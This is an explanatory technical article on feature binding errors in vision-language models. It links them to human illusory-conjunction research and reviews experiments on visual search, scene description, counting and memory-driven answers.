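# Feature binding errors as a source of confident false statements in vision-language models

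## What binding is and how a vision-language model can get it wrong

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Some of its false answers describe things that aren't in the image. Others, called feature binding errors, mention only things that are in the image but attach a colour, position or label to the wrong one. Psychologists studied the same kind of error in people decades before such models existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

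A photograph shows two parked cars, a red one on the left and a blue one on the right. A user asks what colour the left car is, and the model answers that it is blue. The photograph contains a car on the left and a blue car, but the answer wrongly combines the position of one with the colour of the other.

### From the image to the answer

The software first cuts the image into small square patches. A 336 × 336 pixel image cut into patches 14 pixels wide gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches, so each car covers many of them. A vision encoder then turns each patch into a visual token, a long list of numbers (a vector) that represents the patch. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Chodavarapu, 2026) describes the usual next steps. A connector projects the visual tokens into the vector space that a language model uses for words. This language model, called the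 language backbone, then generates text from the combined sequence of image and question. The connector can be as simple as one matrix multiplication, as in the first version of LLaVA, a family of open models. In Idefics2, another open model, the connector condenses the patches into fewer vectors, so each vector no longer corresponds to a single patch.

Three terms describe the inside of the backbone. A layer is one of its successive processing stages, each of which updates the vector at every position in the sequence. The residual stream is the running vector at a position, to which each layer adds its output. An attention head is a part of a layer that copies information from some positions to others. For position i the head computes a query vector qᵢ, and for each position j that i can draw on, a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. The weight on position j is

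wᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d),

where d is the length of the key vectors and the softmax makes the weights positive and sum to one. The head then adds a transformed version of the weighted sum Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ to the residual stream at position i.

In the car example, information about the left car's colour has to get from the visual tokens to the last text position, perhaps through several intermediate positions. The final-layer vector at that last position determines the probabilities of the next word. The most probable word should be "red" if the attention heads that copy the colour information attend mostly to the left car's patches, but it may be "blue" if they attend mostly to the other car's, even when the encoder has represented both colours correctly.

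None of the common designs has a component dedicated to keeping each colour with its car. Chodavarapu notes that the general-purpose attention layers have to do this instead. Training can still produce mechanisms for it that nobody designed.

### Binding, and how it fails in people

Binding means representing which features belong to the same object, not just which features are present. If a photograph shows a red car to the left of a blue car, the list "red, blue, car, car, left, right" describes the photograph and its mirror image equally well, and so would a plain sum of vectors for those features. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, describe the binding problem as the question of how a brain links the features of one object without interference from the features of others, and they argue that vision-language models face the same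 problem.

The best-known account of how people bind features comes from the psychologists Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade. In *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (1980), they proposed that human vision registers simple features such as colour and orientation early, automatically and across the whole visual field at once. Joining these features into objects happens later and needs focused attention, which moves from place to place. In their first experiment, six people searched cards that held 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters. One target was a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, so neither colour nor shape alone identified it. Search time rose linearly with the number of letters, which Treisman and Gelade interpreted as a scan of about 60 milliseconds per letter. When the target had a feature that no other letter shared (any blue letter, or an S), each extra letter added only about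 3 milliseconds on cards that contained the target.

The contrast has since become less sharp. Treisman reported in *Visual Coding of Features and Objects* that people find some combinations, such as colour with size, very quickly. The theory also predicted that if people can't attend to each object in turn, features of different objects should recombine, and people should report objects that are not there.

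Treisman and Schmidt (1982), in *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects*, called such reports illusory conjunctions. Describing a red rose in a grey vase as a green rose in a red vase would involve one. In their first experiment, they briefly showed people three coloured letters in a row with a digit at each end. People had to report the digits first, which kept their attention spread out, and then any coloured letters they had seen. Many answers combined one letter's colour with another's shape. Treisman puts these errors at about one-third of trials, nearly as many as the correct combinations, while Hann (1994), in *Perceived Quality and Number of Illusorily Combined Visual Features*, gives an error rate of 39%.

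The size of that figure tells us little. *Demystifying visual awareness* points out that the experimenters varied the display time to set the difficulty, and such errors are bound to appear at some level between too easy and impossible. A comparison that accounts for misreading and guessing is more informative. *Principles of feature integration in visual perception* (Prinzmetal, 1981) describes a version in which people looked for a target such as a red N. Some displays held a green N and a red X, so people could see the target by combining features wrongly. Others held a green N and no red, so people could see it only by misreading a feature. People wrongly reported the target on 35% of the first kind and 22% of the second. They could misread green as red in either kind, so the 13-point gap is a rough estimate of how many errors wrong combination adds.

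Researchers still dispute whether inattention is the cause. Henderson and McClelland (2020), in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, note that the effect vanished when Treisman and Schmidt dropped the digit task, but that people in that experiment also knew in advance where the target would appear and had less to remember. They attribute many illusory conjunctions between closely spaced items to crowding, the interference between neighbouring shapes in vision. In their own work with widely spaced letters, the effect vanished in an experiment where people always reported the letter before the digits. People may otherwise forget the letter's colour while they report the digits, or the new order may have led them to give the digits less priority. In a later experiment, a cue told people only after the display which to report first. The effect shrank on letter-first trials but did not disappear,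 so forgetting cannot fully explain it.

Hann also points out that if three colours recombined with three letters at random, five of the six possible arrangements (83%) would contain an error. Even if attention matched one letter with its correct colour, the other two would swap colours 50% of the time. The observed error rate of 39% is lower than both figures, which suggests that features keep some trace of where they came from.

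People are not always fully confident in these false reports. Hann's participants searched for a plus sign among separate horizontal and vertical lines, and rated their confidence lower for illusory plus signs than for real ones. *The eye that binds*, however, found more conjunction errors for the letter that people tended to report first and were more confident about overall. It interprets the errors as probably real misperceptions rather than guesses.

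The comparison between people and models needs some care because "attention" means something different in each. In Treisman and Gelade's theory, attention is a limited resource that is directed at one place after another. An attention head in a model computes weights over all available positions at once, and many heads run in parallel. Campbell and colleagues therefore compare models with people who have to answer too fast to inspect objects one by one.

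### Kinds of false statement

An invention is a statement about an object or property that is nowhere in the image. In a recognition failure, the model locates a feature correctly but misidentifies it, for example by reading navy as black. In a misbinding, the model gives a wrong answer using features that are in view but belong to another object, region or image. A misbinding can be a pairing error, where the model combines features of different objects into an object that is not there, or a selection error, where it correctly describes a real object that the user did not ask about.

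Suppose that, in the car example, the red car on the left is a convertible, the blue car on the right is a hatchback, and nothing in the picture is orange. The user asks for a description of the left car. A simple fact-checker might test whether each word of the reply is true of something in the image.

| Category | False reply | Does the word-by-word check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | "A red convertible with a dog in it" (there is no dog) | Yes |
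| Recognition failure | "An orange convertible" | Yes, but not if another object were orange |
| Pairing error | "A blue convertible" | No |
| Selection error | "A blue hatchback" | No |

The answer "blue" in the opening example could fit either of the last two rows. The model may have joined blue to the convertible, or it may have selected the hatchback by mistake. We need a second feature, such as body shape, to tell which. Position is also a feature. If the model wrote "a blue hatchback stands on the left" in a free description, with no question to pick out a car, it would have made a pairing error, because it gave the hatchback the convertible's position.

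The selection error closely resembles an error studied in human memory research. *People with higher autistic traits show stronger binding for color–shape associations* describes "swap" errors, in which a person reports the feature of an item other than the target, and links them to a failure to retrieve the right item.

A recognition failure can also look like a misbinding. If the left car had been violet, a model could have misread it as blue without any influence from the car next to it. Researchers can tell the two apart with Treisman and Schmidt's method of comparing how often wrong answers name a colour that is in the picture with how often they name one that is not.

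Tests of object presence, like the word-by-word check, don't detect binding errors. POPE, a widely used benchmark, asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, gets 82–87% of them right. On Chodavarapu's three-option questions, where random guessing gives 33%, it scored 28% on where objects are and 31% on how many there are. A good presence score therefore doesn't guarantee a correct account of the scene, though these results don't establish misbinding by themselves. Rewording the prompt raised the location score to 41%, and under the original wording the model did no worse on location questions when a plain grey image replaced the photograph, so it may hardly have been using the picture. Chodavarapu also found almost no correlation, over 200 images, between accuracy on such compositional questions and errors about which objects were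 present. The measure was noisy because there were few questions per image, but the result doesn't support the idea that the two failures rise and fall together.

### Probes and activation patching

Even with a well-designed question, the answer "blue" has several possible explanations. The encoder may have encoded the wrong colour. The model may have encoded both colours but attached them to the wrong cars, or it may have retrieved the colour of the wrong car. The right answer may also have been present in the model's internal vectors without affecting the output. Researchers use two main tools to distinguish between these explanations.

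A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given fact from a model's internal vectors. For the cars, researchers would run the model on many two-car pictures, record the vector at a chosen layer and position, and train the classifier to predict the left car's colour from it. They would then test it on new pictures, ideally with combinations of cars and colours absent from the training pictures. High accuracy means that the vector contains the information in a form that a simple classifier can extract, but not that the model uses it. If the left car is red and the probe gives "red" while the model answers "blue", the correct colour was available at that point and later processing lost or overrode it. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, since the information may be there in a form too complicated for the probe.

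Where the probe is applied also matters. A probe that reads red from a patch of the red car shows only that the encoder detected the colour. To show binding, a probe has to recover which car is red from vectors that could carry information about both colours.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an internal vector. Researchers replace the vector with one from another input and see whether the answer changes. For example, they might run the model with the same question on the original photograph and on a copy with the two colours exchanged. Suppose that this time it answers correctly, "red" for the original and "blue" for the copy. They then run the original again, but overwrite the residual stream at one layer and one position with the vector saved from the copy. If the answer moves from "red" towards "blue", that vector carried something the answer depends on.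 Repeating this across layers and positions maps where the colour information travels.

Patching gives stronger evidence than a probe, but it has weaknesses too. The new vector carries everything that differs between the two inputs, so the inputs should differ as little as possible beyond the fact under study. A patch can also fail to change the answer because the model stores a second copy of the information elsewhere.

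Neither tool measures confidence, and "confident" can mean four things: unhedged wording, a high probability on the answer's tokens, a high confidence that the model states when asked, or agreement across repeated answers. A statement can be confident in one sense but not in another. For example, "The left car is blue" contains no hedge, even if the model gave "blue" a probability of 0.55 and "red" nearly all the rest. How often false statements are confident in any of these senses is an empirical question.

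## Why objects that share features are easily confused

A model that handles arbitrary pictures has to represent objects it has never seen, such as a purple fire engine. It can do so efficiently by using one vector for purple and one for fire engines wherever those features occur. A representation that reuses feature vectors across objects in this way is called a compositional code. This reuse risks binding errors when a picture contains several objects.

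### The smallest example

Suppose a network has four numbers with which to represent a scene, and uses these vectors:

red = (1, 0, 0, 0), blue = (0, 1, 0, 0), square = (0, 0, 1, 0), circle = (0, 0, 0, 1).

An encoder might represent an object as the sum of its features, and a scene as the sum of its objects. If the features are listed in the order (red, blue, square, circle), a red square is (1, 0, 1, 0) and a blue circle is (0, 1, 0, 1), so a scene containing both is (1, 1, 1, 1). A scene with a blue square, (0, 1, 1, 0), and a red circle, (1, 0, 0, 1), is also (1, 1, 1, 1). No later layer that receives only this sum can tell the two scenes apart, however large the layer is. Longer vectors don't help, because both scenes still add up to red + blue + square + circle.

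*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) illustrates this "superposition catastrophe" with a red apple and a green pear. It credits Rosenblatt with first pointing out a simple form of the problem in 1961.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, give one reason why a network might add features together. They studied representations that let simple linear classifiers trained on some combinations of features work on all the others. They proved that, if each feature has two values and retraining on a different suitable sample leaves the predictions unchanged, such a representation must be a sum of one vector per feature, with the colour directions at right angles to the shape directions. Real image models fit this pattern only partly. The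 proof also describes each image by a single list of features, which, as they acknowledge, leaves out how attributes bind to objects. It therefore explains why a network might add up the features of one object, but doesn't show that a network has to add up several objects.

### Three ways out

A conjunctive code has a separate vector for each combination of features. With one unit for "red square", another for "blue circle" and so on, the two scenes activate different units. For 10 colours and 10 shapes, this takes 100 units, while a compositional code takes 20. Adding 10 sizes raises these numbers to 1,000 and 30. The network also has to learn each unit separately, so what it learns about red squares doesn't carry over to red circles.

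Another solution is to tag each object's features with an index or a location. A tensor product does this by multiplying every number in the tag by every number in the object's vector. Let left = (1, 0) and right = (0, 1). If the square is on the left in both scenes, the tagged sums are:

| Scene | Left row | Right row |
|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) |
| Blue square, red circle | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |

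The scenes now have different representations, and the network still uses the same vector for red everywhere. The representation has doubled in size and grows with the number of objects the network must keep apart. To read out the left object, the network multiplies the table by the left tag, which returns the left row.

With tags this simple, the tensor product amounts to giving each object its own slot. Greff and colleagues point out that more general tags also work, as long as they are linearly independent. Suppose the right tag is (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with the left tag. Reading out with the left tag now gives the left object plus 0.6 times the right one, or (1, 0.6, 1, 0.6) for the first scene. Red still scores higher than blue, but by a smaller margin, so less noise can reverse their order. Reading out with the corrected vector (1, −0.75) removes the right object's contribution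 exactly but amplifies noise by a quarter. A third object would make exact recovery impossible in general, since three two-dimensional tags cannot be linearly independent.

Some tagging schemes save space by keeping a single unit for each feature and tagging that unit with the object the feature belongs to, for instance through the timing of the unit's activity. Greff and colleagues note that these schemes have difficulty when two objects are both red, because the unit for red then has to carry two tags.

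The network can also process one object at a time. It represents (1, 0, 1, 0), outputs "red square", and then represents (0, 1, 0, 1). This needs no extra units for combinations, but ten objects take ten steps, and the network needs a way to select each object and record which ones it has processed.

### The claimed trade-off

Several researchers argue that these problems reflect a general conflict between reusing features and processing many objects at once. Greff and colleagues apply this argument to how networks represent objects. They argue that a plain network could avoid mixing up objects' features by learning separate features for each object, but then "red" in one object would have nothing in common with "red" in another, and the network would struggle to compare them. They conclude that networks need built-in mechanisms for keeping objects separate.

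In *No Coincidence, George* (2021), Frankland, Webb and Cohen proposed that human capacity limits, such as the handful of items people can hold in mind, are a consequence of efficient generalisation. A revised version by Frankland, Webb and colleagues explains this in terms of code length. If a 1,000-bit code is split evenly between colour and shape, two red objects share the 500 colour bits, so only the other 500 can distinguish them. If the code is split evenly among four features and two objects share three of them, only 250 bits can distinguish them. When fewer bits differ, noise can more easily turn one object's code into another's.

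They also simulated a world of 65,536 possible items, each with two features that could take 256 values. Nearby values had similar codes, which helped the simulated agent judge which of two items was closer to a new one. But this similarity also made it harder to pick out one item by its first feature and report its second, especially when there were many items. With codes tuned for generalisation, the agent could transmit only about 2.5 bits, enough to single out one of about six equally likely items.

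In this simulation, each item's two features were already joined, so the agent could not mispair them. It failed because it retrieved a neighbouring item, which would be a selection error in a vision-language model. The result therefore supports the idea that similarity between items limits performance, but provides little evidence about pairing errors.

Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025), in *Bound by semanticity*, derived exact formulas for a similar conflict. In their simplest model, two stimuli count as similar if they lie within a fixed distance, and the model cannot compare anything further apart. Let b be the share of all stimuli that count as similar to a given one. In the identification task, the model sees n items and has to say which of them matches a probe. It chooses at random among the items that count as similar to the probe. The right item always does, and each of the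 others does with probability b, so the chance of success is

p = (1 − (1 − b)ⁿ) / (nb).

In the generalisation task, the model sees two items and has to say which is closer to a new probe. It succeeds if exactly one counts as similar and otherwise guesses, which gives ½ + b(1 − b). The formulas produce these success rates:

| Share counted as similar (b) | Generalisation, 2 items | Identification, 2 items | Identification, 4 items | Identification, 10 items |
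|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59% | 95% | 86% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 47% | 20% |

Generalisation is best at b = 0.5, but at that value, identifying one item among ten is only twice as accurate as guessing. When the number of items, n, is large, identification accuracy falls roughly as 1/n.

### How far the assumptions hold

Both models depend on limited precision. Frankland and colleagues report that the trade-off disappears without noise, because very sharp similarity then works for both tasks, but that tiny amounts of noise bring it back. An earlier version of their simulation produced the trade-off even without a noise term, because the computer rounded away small differences. Both models also assume a fixed code length, the same codes for all items, and unfamiliar items. A system can escape the limit by learning dedicated codes for combinations it encounters often.

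Nurisso and colleagues state that their theory assumes non-compositional representations, so it doesn't directly cover the pairing of colours with shapes. They did see the conflict between generalisation and identification in a small network and in an image classifier trained on birds. As they gave more weight to judging how closely species are related, the classifier got better at that and worse at telling species apart. They gave two vision-language models a narrower test, asking which of four shapes was closest to a red cross, and accuracy dropped when the cross was far from the shapes. That result fits the assumption of limited precision, but it doesn't show whether the models get worse at identification as they generalise better.

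A network may be able to bind features correctly while still reusing the same feature codes across objects. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) trained transformers from scratch on artificial scenes with several objects. Given enough of the possible feature combinations in training, the models learned to recognise combinations they had never seen, even though each scene had to fit into one vector. This is evidence against Campbell and colleagues' suggestion that if fine-tuning cured binding errors, it would do so by eliminating compositional codes, which would harm generalisation.

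These models combined features by something closer to multiplication than addition. Suppose red and square are both (1, 0), blue and circle are both (0, 1), and each colour number is multiplied by each shape number. The red square becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) and the blue circle becomes (0, 0, 0, 1), which add up to (1, 0, 0, 1). A blue square and a red circle give a different sum, (0, 1, 1, 0). Like a conjunctive code, this code has an entry for each combination, but the network builds the entries from reusable parts and doesn't have to learn each one. The full code still takes 100 numbers for 10 colours and 10 shapes.

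Uselis and colleagues studied CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with captions by turning each into one vector. They found that its scene vectors were close to sums of object vectors, and that probes could recover the objects from them. But CLIP seemed to build each object vector in a way specific to that object's combination of features, which probably keeps its image and text vectors from matching for new combinations. So a network can both reuse features and bind them, though ordinary training may not produce one that does. These results don't remove the limit on how many objects a network can handle at once.

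### Does a transformer ever form the sum?

The language backbone usually receives many visual tokens, so one can hold (1, 0, 1, 0) and another (0, 1, 0, 1) without the two being added into the ambiguous total. Greff and colleagues themselves count the positions in a self-attention model as a kind of slot. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested DINOv2-Large, an image model, and found that probes recovered 92% of the information about which coloured shapes were present from the full set of patch tokens, but only 49% from the single token that summarises the image. *I Walk the Line* (2026) cites findings of binding mechanisms in vision, language and multimodal transformers, which are evidence against the view that binding needs a special architecture.

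The probe results are good evidence against the idea that the information is lost at the start. But they don't show whether the model uses that information correctly later, when it has to gather an object's features from many patches and then retrieve the right ones to answer a question.

The attention formula shows how a model can fetch information from the wrong object. Suppose a user asks for the size of the red square, and an attention head gives each object's token 3 points for each feature that matches "red square". The red square scores 6, a blue square or red circle scores 3, and a blue circle scores 0. The softmax converts these scores into weights proportional to e⁶ ≈ 403, e³ ≈ 20 and e⁰ = 1.

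| Other objects in the scene | Weight on the red square |
|---|---|
| 1 blue square | 95% |
| 20 blue circles | 95% |
| 20 blue squares | 50% |

One object that shares a feature with the target receives as much attention as twenty that share none. With 20 blue squares, half of the information the attention head retrieves comes from the wrong objects, even though every token is correct. If those squares are all small and the target is large, the model may well answer "small", which would be a selection error. A pairing error could arise if different heads retrieved the colour and the shape and favoured different objects.

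Doubling all the scores brings the weight with 20 blue squares back to 95%, so whether objects get confused depends on how sharply trained models distinguish them in practice. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) attributes binding errors in Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model, to this sort of interference between compositional codes. A model could also find objects by an internal position index, in which case objects with similar indices would interfere instead.

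### What the theory predicts

More objects should mean more errors, whether the trouble lies in summing or in fetching.

Shared features distinguish the two explanations. Campbell and colleagues expect a group of a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle to produce false reports of a yellow X. In a pure sum, the only other set of three objects with the same total is a yellow X and two green triangles. Three objects with three different colours and three different shapes share their total with five other sets, so a pure sum is less ambiguous when features repeat. If errors rise with shared features while the number of objects stays the same, that suggests interference between similar objects during gathering or fetching.

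Errors should also fall when a model handles objects one at a time, for example when each appears in its own image. A fair test would keep each object at its original size, since a close-up also makes features easier to recognise. It would also use questions about features that differ between the objects, because a model that confuses two red cars will still correctly answer "red" when asked for the colour.

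## Experiments with artificial scenes: searching, describing and counting

Campbell and colleagues tested these predictions in 2024 on four commercial models: GPT-4V and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Gemini Ultra 1.5 from Google and Claude Sonnet 3.5 from Anthropic. They generated every scene by computer so they could control how many objects it contained and how many features those objects shared. Later models do far better on some of the same tasks, so the results below are from 2024 unless a later date is given.

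### Searching for one object among many

The first experiment adapted Treisman and Gelade's search task. In the easy version, the model had to say whether a scene with 4 to 50 red circles also contained anything green. In the hard version, it looked for a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so neither colour nor shape alone was enough to identify the target. Each version had 1,000 images, half of them with a target, and another 2,000 images used rendered spheres and cubes. Every model was perfect on the easy version, however many circles there were. On the hard version, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number grew.

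The number of objects can't be the whole reason, since the easy scenes had just as many. Campbell and colleagues conclude that objects sharing features interfere with each other. But a model can detect green at a resolution far too coarse to tell an L from a T, so the hard scenes may just have been harder to see.

In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) showed the same images, with up to 256 objects, to 1,250 people and three small Google models, and asked whether there was a solid yellow square. In flat images, the models made few errors when all the other objects were yellow circles, so they could evidently tell the shapes apart at that size. When the other objects were yellow circles and blue squares, the models wrongly reported a yellow square in more than half of the largest scenes that had none.

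Pairing errors should produce false reports like these, because the scene contains plenty of yellow and plenty of squares to combine. But when Zhang and colleagues added textured yellow squares to rendered scenes, the models missed up to 79% of the real targets and almost never reported one that wasn't there. Wrong combinations might occasionally hide a real target, but they should also create false ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models default to "present" or "absent" when a scene gets complicated, and they leave open whether a binding failure causes this.

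One of their comparisons is hard to explain by simple interference. Replacing some of the yellow circles and blue squares with blue circles leaves fewer objects that share a feature with the target, a yellow square: 85 instead of 127 in a scene of 128. This made the task easier for people, probably because they could ignore everything blue, but harder for the models. The models could be adding up features across the scene. Without blue circles, yellow objects outnumber circles by one only because the target is present, and adding blue circles removes this pattern. But a model seems unlikely to detect a difference of one among dozens of objects, so the variety of the scene may matter in some other way.

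The search results also look different on newer models. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) tested searches for a red T among red Ls and black Ts, with 25 images for each combination of conditions. All the models scored 100% when the target had a unique colour. With 32 letters and no unique feature, GPT-4o scored 50%, the same as guessing, and o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, scored 54%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90%, or 98% when it could reason before answering. The two strongest models in the test, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also scored 98%.

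Nearly all the errors in this experiment were misses. GPT-4o scored 50% on images with 32 letters and made hardly any false reports, so it must have answered "no" to almost every image, including almost all of those that contained the target. It failed severely at search, but this doesn't indicate that it combined a red L and a black T into a red T. Campbell and colleagues reported overall accuracy, which doesn't separate misses from false reports, so their search result can't show how often the models reported objects that were not there.

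False reports can also be mistaken for binding errors. In another of Wick's tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 had to say whether there was a tilted bar among vertical ones. On images where every bar was vertical, it was right only 51 times out of 100. Those images contained no tilt that the model could have assigned to the wrong bar, so it must have invented a tilted bar or misread a vertical one.

Wick also recorded how many reasoning tokens (pieces of text generated before the answer) the models used. When the target was present, GPT-5.5 used about five more tokens for each extra letter in the hard search and almost no extra tokens in the easy one. This would fit a model that handles letters one at a time. But Claude Opus 4.8 was just as accurate and typically used only about five tokens in total, so the task doesn't require lengthy written reasoning.

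### Describing scenes and comparing pairs

Campbell and colleagues tested interference more directly by asking the model to describe every object in a scene in a structured format. The scenes held 10 to 15 flat shapes or 8 to 12 rendered ones. They measured the risk of interference by counting feature triplets, which are groups of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one, like the green X, green triangle and yellow triangle described earlier. A scene of twelve objects contains no triplets if no two objects share a colour or shape, but 72 if the objects cover every combination of three colours and four shapes.

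They scored each description by its edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn it into the correct list. Errors rose with both the number of triplets and the number of objects. This favors interference between similar objects over a pure sum of features as the explanation for the errors.

The result is weaker evidence of what kind of errors the models made, because an omitted object or a misread colour adds to the edit distance just as a wrong combination does. Campbell and colleagues also changed the number of triplets by changing the variety of colours and shapes, so scenes with many triplets contained objects that looked more alike in general. A stronger test would follow Treisman and Schmidt in comparing errors that involve features in the scene with errors that involve features absent from it.

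The last experiment used 200 visual analogy problems. Each problem showed a source pair of coloured shapes and two target pairs, and the models had to choose the target pair with the same relations as the source, for example "same shape, different colour". Depending on the condition, the three pairs appeared in a single image or in three separate images. The models also had to list the features of all the objects.

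| Model | All features: one image | All features: separate images | Analogy: one image | Analogy: separate images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 85% | 100% | 91% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini Ultra 1.5 | 100% | 100% | 56% | 60% |

Campbell and colleagues interpret the gains as evidence that poor visual reasoning may come from trouble with scenes of several objects. GPT-4V's results fit this well, since it listed the shapes and colours perfectly from separate images and made errors only when the pairs shared an image. Gemini's results fit badly, because it listed every feature correctly from the single image and still did little better on the analogy than the 50% expected from guessing. Its main problem seems to have been comparing the relations. Besides reducing interference, separate images show which objects form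 a pair and may give each object more detail.

Huang and colleagues cite a similar case from Yizhe Zhang and colleagues (2024), who asked vision-language models to describe the objects in one cell of a Raven matrix, a reasoning puzzle laid out as a grid of patterns. A model reportedly merged the contents of neighbouring cells, and made fewer errors when it received the cells as separate images. If so, it could recognise the patterns but assigned some of them to the wrong cells. The example illustrates misbinding well but does not show how common it is.

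### Counting and the merging of objects

Counting is the most disputed of these tasks. To count correctly, a model has to treat each object as separate and count it only once. If two neighbouring triangles have nearly the same internal vectors, the model may register them as one and report five triangles instead of six. If it goes through the triangles in turn, it may lose track of which ones it has counted and count one twice. Mispaired colours and shapes can't cause either error, since swapping features between two green triangles still leaves two green triangles. The failure would have to involve position, the only feature that distinguishes identical objects.

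Campbell and colleagues showed their four models between 1 and 20 objects and varied the feature entropy of the scene by making the objects the same in colour and shape, different in one of these, or different in both. Accuracy was very high up to about five objects and dropped sharply from six. It was highest when every object was different and lowest when all were identical, as the merging account predicts. Four image generators asked to draw between one and ten animals or foods showed a similar limit.

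Later experiments on open models don't reproduce this order. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues, 2026) used the same four combinations with one to nine objects. It tested models from two families, InternVL2 and Qwen3-VL. The last part of each model's name gives its approximate size in billions of parameters.

| Objects in the scene | InternVL2-1B | InternVL2-4B | Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
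|---|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 24% | 40% | 70% | 91% |
| Same colour, different shapes | 24% | 43% | 61% | 67% |
| Different colours, same shape | 30% | 40% | 72% | 92% |
| All different | 27% | 35% | 72% | 79% |

The largest model scored 11 points higher when the objects were identical than when they all differed. It did worst on mixed shapes in a single colour, which the merging account doesn't predict. *Counting Circuits* (Che, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared black dots with multi-coloured polygons. Qwen2.5-VL-7B counted 76% of the dot images correctly and 54% of the polygon images. Qwen3-VL-8B also did slightly better on dots, while LLaVA-1.5-7B did worse on them.

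The prompts may explain part of the disagreement. Campbell and colleagues told the models to describe each object before giving the total, whereas the later experiments asked only for the total. A model that has to write "green triangle" fifteen times can easily lose its place in the list, even if it detected all fifteen triangles. The later tests also stopped at nine or ten objects and used much smaller models. Still, if identical objects were hard to count mainly because their vectors interfere, one would expect at least some of that difficulty in these tests too. The effect of feature entropy on counting is therefore much less certain than it seemed in 2024.

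### Answers from memory

A model may not count at all if it recognises what is in the picture. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar subjects by giving mammals a fifth leg, adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and adding or removing stars and stripes on national flags. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, counted perfectly on the original pictures. On the altered ones, their accuracy averaged 17% across seven kinds of task and was only 2% for extra legs. They gave the familiar answer 76% of the time.

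Merging, rather than memory, could account for some of these errors, because a model that mistakes two of five legs for one also counts four. Images with something removed can help distinguish the two explanations. If a flag is missing a star, a model that answers from memory should report too many stars, while a model that merges objects should report too few. The flags and game boards included both additions and removals, so the high overall rate of familiar answers favours memory, but separate figures for the removals would be better evidence.

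Removing the background from the pictures raised accuracy to 38% and cut familiar answers to 35%. Vo and colleagues conclude that the background prompts the model to answer from memory. But removing the background also removes other things the model could confuse with the target, so this result doesn't distinguish between the explanations very well.

One of their tasks comes close to testing for misbinding. They drew grids in which the number of marks per cell rises from the edge towards the centre, then changed one cell to break the pattern. The models counted the marks in that cell correctly only 22% of the time, and 56% of their wrong answers gave the number that the pattern predicted. But cells at the same distance from the edge hold the same number of marks, so the predicted number was usually also the number in a neighbouring cell. The models may have continued the pattern, or they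 may have counted the marks in a neighbouring cell, which would be a selection error. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by using a pattern in which the number predicted for the changed cell appears in none of the cells around it.

Some evidence suggests that models register the correct count before they give the familiar one. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied probes to two Qwen models processing images from this benchmark. When the models gave the familiar count, a probe at one or more middle layers assigned the correct count a probability above 50% in 50% of cases for the smaller model and 63% for the larger. Later layers favoured the familiar count. In those cases the correct count was apparently available but then overridden, which is a different failure from merging legs or stars.

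Models can draw less on memory when a picture shows plain shapes, as Campbell and colleagues' scenes did, but memory can still interfere. Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, asked four models to count overlapping circles arranged like the Olympic logo. All four were at least 83% accurate with five circles, but all except Claude Sonnet 3.5 fell to near zero with six. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted images with more than five circles, it answered "five" 99.7% of the time.

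### Blurred vision or crowded objects

The overlapping-circles test was one of seven simple tasks, on which the four models averaged 58% accuracy. The original paper compared their vision to that of a person with myopia or, at worst, a blind person making educated guesses. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) objected to the title and this comparison. The debate matters for binding because a model that can't make out small details will give wrong answers even if it combines features correctly.

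Several of the paper's results are evidence against general blurriness. Image size had little effect on most of the tasks, but spacing had a large effect. Claude Sonnet 3.5 counted the circles correctly in 66% of images where they overlapped and in 100% of images where they were separate. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues also trained probes on the vision encoders of two small open models. The probes detected whether two circles overlapped, and counted how often two lines crossed, with at least 99.47% accuracy. So the encoders had preserved these details, at least in those models and for those two tasks.

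Their circled-letter task looks more like misbinding. A red oval surrounds one letter of a word, and the model has to name that letter. The models could spell out the word with the oval on it, but they named the circled letter correctly only 79% of the time and often gave a letter next to it instead. They had read the letters and detected the oval, but attached the oval to the wrong letter. Adding spaces between the letters raised Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy by about 21 points and GPT-4o's by about 13. A vague sense of position would also produce these errors, and it may not be possible to separate the two explanations in this task.

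In general, enlarging the whole picture should help a model that can't resolve details, unless the software shrinks it again before encoding. Moving objects apart without enlarging them should help a model that mixes up neighbours. To test the newer models, Wick kept the letters in the same positions and blurred the image until each letter was a smear a few pixels wide. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still found the target at every level of blur. Low resolution therefore doesn't seem to limit these models much in search, but this is little evidence about the weaker models that failed with sharp images.

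### A total that never reaches the answer

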